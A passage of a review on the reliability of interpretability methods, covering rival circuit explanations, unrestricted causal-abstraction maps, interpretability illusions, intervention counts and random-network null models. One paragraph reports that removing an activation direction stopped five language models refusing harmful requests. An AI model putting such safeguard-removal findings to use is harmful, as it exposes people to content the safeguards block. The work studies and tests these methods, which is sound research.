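Dhawan concludes that a claim should specify the model family, the intervention, the way of describing the circuit and the trained version. "T4 and T5 cells produce the motion estimate" is too broad. A better claim would be "in 40 of the 50 released versions of this model, silencing the output of the T4 and T5 cells disrupts the motion estimate on at least six of eight clips of moving stripes". Even that claim doesn't show how the cells contribute, because silencing them also removes 8 of the 34 inputs to the part of the model that produces the estimate.

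Ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task also showed one of the fly's motion illusions, so the illusion is not good evidence that the fly-like wiring is responsible.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating a measurement reveals random errors but not an error that every run shares. When Dhawan calculated the attribution estimates three times, the correlations between runs were above 0.9999. The runs agreed this closely both for estimates that had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects and for estimates that had a correlation of 0.13. Two methods can also agree because they share an error, so their agreement is stronger evidence when they rely on different assumptions.

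In another test, Dhawan searched for small circuits while replacing each deleted signal with its average over the same video. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with only four or five connections. But only three of the 16 circuits contained a path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The other 13 could not have carried information from the video. That information came from the averages, which were calculated from the same video the network was supposed to be analysing. When Dhawan set the deleted signals to zero instead, the search found no working circuit of up to 60 connections in any of the ten versions. Checking the circuits against the known wiring revealed the problem, whereas repeating the search with the same averages would probably have produced more of these impossible circuits.

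## Rival explanations that fit the same evidence

Repeating an experiment cannot help researchers choose between two explanations that predict the same result. Philosophers say the evidence *underdetermines* the choice. Statisticians have a related concept, *non-identifiability*. Suppose a device multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. A statistician who sees only the inputs and outputs might find that *a* × *b* is 6, but could not tell whether the two numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, however much of this data they collect. Measuring the value between the two steps would reveal both numbers.

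Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, but several explanations may still fit everything they measure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations of the same behaviour, in the same kind of terms, as incompatible if the explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "The network adds" and "these neurons hold the running total" are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels of detail.

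### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, so a program could search it exhaustively.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret its parts afterwards. One test of this strategy went through every possible circuit in a network, deleting everything else and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. It found 85 circuits that always did.

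The program then tested ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.9 when only the second is 1, 1.0 when only the first is 1, and 2.1 when both are 1. If any activation above 0.5 counts as a 1, the neuron is an OR gate. With a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate, and with a cut-off of 0.95 it copies the first input. The choice of cut-off affects how to read the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. The program found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount, because the program did not test gates spread across several neurons.

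Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on this network. For each, they searched for ways to map the algorithm's intermediate steps onto neurons and ranges of activation, and tested every mapping with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm, after leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered.

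These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. All 85 circuits can compute exclusive-or by themselves, and they become rivals only when someone calls one of them *the* circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list this step, from showing that an explanation works to claiming that it is the only one, among the common gaps between evidence and claims. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established.

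The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each passed an interventional test. But exclusive-or has only four input combinations, so a wrong mapping has few chances to fail.

### Larger networks and busier ones

Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on networks of several sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the program found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

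By contrast, the number of explanations fell when a network was trained on more gates at once, up to four. Adding gates beyond that made no clear difference. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network trained on more gates should use its activations more efficiently.

A language model is much larger than these networks and performs many more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its first part had two layers of 128 neurons, but its last few layers had only three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits in those last layers that preserved the network's answers. Joining any of these to the complete first part gives a circuit for the whole network, so it has at least 3,209 such circuits.

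This was still a simple task, and the researchers deliberately made the end of the network small enough to search. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The mappings in those experiments were simple, since each linked ranges of activation to a 0 or a 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be as complicated as anyone liked. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

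- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice. If they hold, calling an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network rules out nothing about the network's internal steps, unless the map between the algorithm and the network is limited in some way.

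Suppose a researcher says that a certain layer of the network that adds *X* + *Y* + *Z* computes *P* = *X* + *Y*, when in fact the layer only stores the three numbers separately. Every input produces different activations, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Its entry for the activations produced by 2 + 3 + 4 gives *P* as 5. When the researcher changes *P* to 8, the table supplies activations that make the network answer 12. Every intervention succeeds, even though the map, not the layer, adds *X* and *Y*.

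To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as maps. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. On Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, interventions through the learned map gave the algorithm's answer 100 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't meet its last assumption.

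However, a map can exist and still be hard to find. In another experiment, the task was to compare two pairs of objects, and one proposed algorithm began by copying the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

### Three ways to limit the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't act as lookup tables. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a complicated map was almost perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A linear map came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's. We would expect this if linear maps reveal what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. The linear map was also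 sometimes more accurate than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

Linear maps could also miss real structure. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a non-linear example in a pretrained large language model.

A second reply is to require the map to generalise. The map that scored 100 per cent had been tested on new sentences, but with names that appeared in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names, and a test using only those names would not have revealed this.

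Geiger and colleagues defend this requirement in their response to the theorem. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers had replied that the object's causal structure must match the program's. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that even a causal match is not enough if it can be arbitrarily complicated.

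Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but they argue that some such implementations explain nothing. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, are either both matching or both mismatched. If the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that only lists the shapes and faces already tested gives no prediction about arrows. On this view, whether to allow non-linear maps depends on which maps lead to correct predictions for a given kind of system, and the answer may differ between brains and language models.

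Generalisation is a demanding test, but it can't remove every rival, because two maps might agree on all the new names in a test and disagree on the next one. Joshi and colleagues give the third reply, that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't separate and justify any assumption they use to narrow that set, which they call an *equivalence class*. Similarly, two iron filings can belong to the same equivalence class when they are only looked at and weighed, but to different ones once a magnet shows that one is magnetised.

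Suppose every cheerful text in a dataset is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics. A method that learns a language model's features from this dataset may find a direction that separates the two groups, but researchers can't tell from the data whether the direction represents mood or topic. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that provably recovers such concepts, up to their order and scale, if the training examples vary them enough. Researchers can check for this variation by looking for gloomy texts about sport, and can add some if there are none. They have no comparable check if their only reason for using a linear map is that others do.

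### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Even when researchers agree to look for a single direction, they may disagree about what they have found. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

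| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | *x* | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | *x* | 1 |

Only the third unit seems to contribute to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1). A researcher swaps in activations from an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if this direction carried the input, even though neither of the first two units affects the output when the network runs normally. The swap changed the output because the first unit supplied the information and the second supplied the connection to the output.

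Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched a multi-layer perceptron in layer 8 for a direction that carries the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this component contributed little. Swapping activations along the best direction reduced the gap between the names by 46.7 per cent, but swapping all the component's activations increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

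For comparison, swapping along a direction in the running list of numbers that the layers share reduced the gap by 140.7 per cent, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. Removing the disconnected part of that direction still left a reduction of 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, to the third unit of the small network. Both sides agree that this unit carries the signal, but only part of its direction lines up with the output weights. When they kept just that part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction would also be an illusion.

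Their figure depends on using the shortened direction without restoring its length. A full swap along the same line adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the units, which makes the output exactly 5. But a full swap also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line in this network. Neither calculation makes the test reject the illusory direction while accepting the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues noted that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. The example shows how the effect can arise, but the evidence for calling it an illusion has to come from real models.

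In GPT-2 small, swapping along the disputed direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. They also objected to measuring the gap between the two names' logits, because halving a tiny gap has no practical effect. That is true in general, but the gap here was originally about 3.5. The swap reduced it by 46.7 per cent, which lowered the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the direction had a substantial effect.

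Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues had fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that just makes the model return the other fact's answer would pass this test. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on different ones.

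Much of the dispute depends on what is being claimed about the direction. The intervention supports the claim that changing the direction changes the answer, but the result of swapping the whole component counts against the claim that the model normally uses this component to pass on the names' position. A defender of the second claim could say that the component contains two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, since their results suggest that the same pattern would appear in most such components between two parts of a circuit. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

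### How many interventions a claim needs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. If a mechanism that contradicts a claim would produce exactly the same results as the real one in every available experiment, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, the amount of data needed depends on how much the results would differ.

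The measure of this difference is the *information distance*, *D*\*. For any two mechanisms, we can ask how strongly the result of one experiment favours the true mechanism over the false one, on average. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two mechanisms give to the result. Then

*D*\* = max<sub>*w*</sub> min<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w*<sub>*a*</sub> KL(*P*<sub>θ</sub><sup>*a*</sup> ‖ *P*<sub>θ′</sub><sup>*a*</sup>)

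Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would falsify the claim, and *P*<sup>*a*</sup> gives the probabilities of the possible results of experiment *a*. The weights *w* are the shares of trials assigned to each experiment. So *D*\* is the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials optimally.

Suppose a researcher wants a procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. If *D*\* is zero, the procedure can assert the claim with probability at most α even when it is true, however long it runs. If *D*\* is positive, a procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs on average at least

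log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If *D*\* is 0.1, the researcher needs at least about 30 interventions.

Suppose that swapping the outputs of a certain set of attention heads switches the model's answer 95 per cent of the time, and the claim is that it does so more than 80 per cent of the time. The hardest rival to exclude is a set that succeeds exactly 80 per cent of the time. The distance *D*\* is then about 0.094, so the minimum is 32 interventions. The minimum rises to about 180 if the claim is "more than 90 per cent", and to about 3,200 if it is "more than 94 per cent". When the threshold is close to the true rate, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the minimum.

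*D*\* also depends on what an experimenter can measure. He and colleagues built two small systems that respond to inputs in exactly the same way, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. When an experimenter could see only the inputs and outputs, *D*\* was zero. Recording a single internal unit was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

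He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to say whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer, meaning that swapping those units' activations switched the final answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

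They also studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seeds. All six chose the right name in at least 98.9 per cent of sentences like the one about Mary and John. The smallest set had three attention heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. (This is far fewer than Wang and colleagues' 26 heads because the rest of the network stays in place, so the set needs only to carry the deciding signal.)

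In each of the five other models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the test. This answer is unique, unlike the thousands that Méloux and colleagues found, but only for the given set size, threshold and kind of swap. It also shows only where the signal travels, not what algorithm produces it.

He and colleagues then tested seven larger language models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights, on three tasks. For each combination of model and task, a search proposed small sets of heads. Before the main experiment, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims, compared with the 80 per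 cent that the ranges were meant to cover.

Almost all these claims succeeded, partly because each required only one set of heads that works, and the search had already found promising ones. Showing that no smaller set works takes many more interventions. Ruling out every single head in a model took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested, and in six of the 16 combinations they established the exact size of the smallest set. For recalling capital cities, the smallest set had two heads in one model and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, though all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

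Simply estimating a set's success rate from a sample would have been less reliable. With 100 sentences, this method accepted a claim 38 per cent of the time when the claim was false by half a percentage point, partly because trying more sets makes it more likely that one will do well by luck.

### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

When two explanations pass the same tests, scientists often prefer the simpler one. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two studies of the same algorithmic task whose explanations both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms, so researchers needed a rule like this to choose between them. The paper calls qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true *explanatory virtues*, and it ranks simplicity among the most important for choosing between rivals.

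Simplicity has several meanings. *Parsimony* is the number of things an explanation posits, *conciseness* is the length of its description, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation with three attention heads that each do something complicated is more parsimonious than one with six heads that all do the same simple thing, but the second may be more concise. A table of 1,000 sums is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can generate it.

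Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity is evidence about a network only if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks do tend to learn compact solutions. But trained networks also contain redundancy, as self-repair shows, so the smallest circuit that works may leave out much of what the network does.

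Another virtue is being *hard to vary*. *Evaluating Explanations* scores an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise this score. Suppose adding an exception for one odd result makes the data eight times as probable, which adds three bits to the score, but the exception takes ten bits to describe. Adding it lowers the score by seven bits. This criterion penalises explanations that researchers have patched to fit each new result, but two very different explanations could both be hard to vary.

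An explanation has the virtue of *fruitfulness* if it succeeds with observations that nobody had when it was proposed. Fruitfulness is a better way to choose between rivals, because new observations can distinguish explanations that fit the old ones equally well.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers see no need to show that an explanation is the only one that fits the evidence, as long as it predicts what a model will do and helps people control it. For example, He and colleagues certified that, in five language models, removing some direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of these requests, down from between 65 and 91 per cent. Even if several other directions had the same effect, the result would be just as useful for assessing how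 easily these models' safeguards could be removed.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs matters only if it carries over to others. Researchers have found, for example, that probes built on sparse autoencoders can fail when the kind of text changes. Two explanations might work equally well in the laboratory, but only one might work after the model is released. Someone relying on an explanation therefore has to rule out the rivals that would fail in the cases they care about, even if they aren't looking for a unique explanation.

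How many rival explanations researchers must rule out depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model towards a group of related concepts may require only identifying the region of activation space that the group occupies, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours.

Rival explanations are sometimes harmless. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. The 85 circuits for exclusive-or, however, agree only on the network's answers. Any of them can be used to predict those answers, but anyone who wants to delete a neuron without breaking the network needs to know which circuits would survive the deletion.

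## Severe tests and control models

Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a language model's activations with 80 per cent accuracy. The model may represent sentiment, but the probe may only be detecting traces of words that correlate with it, such as "terrible". If a probe on an untrained network would also have reached 80 per cent, the score is no evidence that training taught the model anything about sentiment.

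In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and it must have passed a *severe test*, which is one it probably would not have passed so well if it were false. A high score on its own shows only that the hypothesis agrees with the data.

How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. GPT-2 small made many more errors when Wang and colleagues added a second "Mary" to their sentences, but not when they added another "John". A model that did not use repetition would be very unlikely to behave like this, so the experiment severely tested the claim that GPT-2 small uses repetition. It hardly tested the claim that 26 particular heads perform the task, because many other circuits that detect repetition would have produced the same errors.

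Searching for a good result makes a test less severe. If a researcher tries all 144 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, a few are likely to pass by chance. Reporting one that passed therefore provides almost no evidence, though the same head with the same score would provide some if the researcher had named it in advance.

An explanation can beat a single rival without having been tested well. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that hypothesis as strongly as possible. But Mayo points out that the swan barely tests the 90 per cent figure, since seeing a white swan would be no surprise if the true figure were 30. In interpretability, the rival is often a network with random weights. Beating it rules out one way the explanation could be wrong, but there may be many others.

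### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

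The salmon served as a *null model*, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. For a neural network, the simplest null model is the same architecture with random weights. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Although the randomised network had never learned anything about reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

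The standard remedy for the neuroscientists' mistake was to correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, because the evidence often fails to single out one explanation. This can lead to false discoveries, explanations that fail on new inputs, and explanations that change when a researcher changes the dataset or the method's settings. In other cases, no explanation the method allows fits well, for example if the method considers only linear features and the network's features are not linear. A null model helps mainly with false discoveries.

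To use null models in a statistical test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* null networks, and counts the number *k* of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 null networks, none of which reaches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, because each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest if the trained one were just another null network. If one null network matched the trained network's score, *p* would be 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

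Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks, although those on the later layers came closer.

The next task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. A word's identity is strong evidence of its part of speech, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

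The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in a small Pythia model. This time the null networks kept the trained *embeddings* and only the layers above them were random. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the model seems to build some knowledge of geography in its layers, but much of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

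### Choosing a null model

A null model removes one thing and keeps others, and the choice of what to remove determines which rival explanation the test can exclude. Méloux and colleagues list several kinds of null model.

| Null model | What it keeps | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Any network of this shape would give this score on this text |
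| Layers random, embeddings trained | Also what training stored about each token | The embeddings account for the score |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | That block makes no difference |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The particular neurons make no difference |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training added nothing relevant |
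| Labels shuffled | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The method can fit any labels |

Some controls are useless for some tests. For example, rotating the activations can't lower the score of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions just as easily. But rotation is a sensible control for a claim about individual neurons.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". A *p*-value of 0.048 shows only that random networks would rarely score so high, not that the explanation is 95 per cent likely to be true. A trained network could differ from random ones because it has learned a mechanism that the researcher hasn't thought of.

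### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe what its dictionary entries respond to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each model.

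A language model described 100 entries sampled from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated that entry. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped.

The researchers also included a control that should score poorly. They ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so the activations no longer carried consistent information about the text. This control scored close to chance. The measure can therefore detect when information about the text is missing, though it is much worse at detecting when the effects of training are missing.

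A likely reason is that random layers preserve much of the structure of language. An entry that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, and even an untrained network can pass on the fact that this word occurred. Heap and colleagues found that entries from randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference. The range of tokens isn't a reliable measure of abstraction either, since entries from the noise control also responded to a wide range.

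The paper's title slightly overstates its results. In the smaller models, descriptions of entries from the randomised versions scored noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which autoencoders did distinguish trained networks from random ones, one on single-layer transformers and the other on models trained on chess games. They suggest chess may differ because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the way most words are.

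The method of randomising also mattered. Versions with random weights of the same average size as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the version with its original starting weights did. Using only the starting weights might have made the measures seem better at distinguishing trained from random networks than they are.

### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which computes how active each entry is, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction each entry stands for. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move during training, but only within about 37 degrees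 of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

The main experiments used a layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 entries. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language of Paris.

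Those headline figures take the best baseline for each measure. For one common autoencoder design, the averages over three seeds were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

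Only the soft-frozen autoencoder matched the trained one on causal editing. Across all the models, layers and designs that Korznikov and colleagues compared, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at capturing variation in all 30 comparisons, at predicting concepts in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Training an autoencoder therefore achieves something, but a score of 0.69 would look respectable to anyone who didn't know that random directions can produce it.

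The randomness of the soft-frozen baseline is also debatable. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given feature, and infer that the baseline succeeds without finding meaningful directions. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1. Training could therefore have tilted many entries a long way towards meaningful directions.

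A further experiment helps to answer this objection. With the limit tightened to 0.95, an entry can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the concept prediction score fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Tilting therefore seems to explain only a small part of the baseline's success.

The interpretability score also needs careful reading, because it measures whether a description predicts when an entry is active. That depends on the encoder, which was still trained in the soft-frozen baseline, so the frozen encoder is the fairer null model. Only about 30 per cent of its entries scored above 0.7, whereas trained entries averaged 0.90 and guessing would score 0.5. Even so, 30 per cent is surprisingly high for an encoder with random weights.

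The size of the dictionary partly explains the results for predicting concepts. The test searches tens of thousands of entries for the one most closely related to a concept, such as a positive review. Some entries will be related to it by chance, just as some heads will pass when a researcher tries all 144.

Korznikov and colleagues also used five autoencoder entries at a time to predict each concept, because entries may be meaningful in groups rather than singly. The best baselines were still only 3 to 8 per cent behind. They add that people who use autoencoders usually label and alter entries one at a time, so much of that work would be undermined if entries were meaningful only in groups.

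They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. This avoids the question of whether a language model has "true features" at all. Four autoencoder designs each captured about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Capturing most of the variation is therefore a weak test of whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

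Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes the measures and does not judge sparse autoencoders themselves. A new design that clearly beat all three baselines would have passed a harder test than existing designs have passed.

### Six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had applied the same thinking to circuits a little earlier. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from small transformers that a program had built to carry out known algorithms, so the right circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were in GPT-2 small. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and the other completes a date with a later year. The last two were in very small transformers. One continues repeated sequences (induction), and the other fills in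 variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

The study set three demanding standards:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs. The test allowed anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on an input should have no statistical relationship to how well the full model does on it.
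- *Minimality*: the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. To judge a connection, the researchers compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing one that they had added to the circuit at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known algorithms | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
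| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

(The caption of the original table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would mean a failure here. The detailed results show that a tick means a pass. They also contradict the main text about the Python circuit, which passes for minimality in the text but has many unnecessary connections in the appendix.)

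The circuit for Mary and John did better than the full model on 24 per cent of inputs, and the other three trained circuits did better on 3 to 10 per cent. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that their circuit preserved 87 per cent of the gap between the names. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on nearly every sentence can preserve most of the gap on average and still fail the equivalence test.

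A pass in these tests means only that the researchers did not detect a fault, so almost anything would pass a test with too little data. The dataset for the induction circuit had only 40 passages of text, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests for equivalence and independence miss a real fault. The induction circuit's pass for independence is therefore weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Mayo and Spanos (2006) propose severity partly to deal with this problem and the opposite one, in which a test is so sensitive that it detects trivial differences.

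Shi and colleagues also compared the trained circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. The circuits for the Mary-and-John and later-years tasks were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. The published circuits are clearly not arbitrary, though a large random circuit may do badly just because it lacks one or two crucial connections.

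When the researchers replaced the removed activations with those from an altered sentence, removing the circuit alone reduced performance on the two GPT-2 tasks more than removing the whole model did. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore poor evidence by itself that the circuit is correct. The researchers could also delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, with little effect on faithfulness.

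### Does a model's explanation reuse the cause of its answer?

A random network is a poor control for some claims because it can't do the task. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied one such case, asking whether a language model explaining an answer it has just given draws on whatever caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason.

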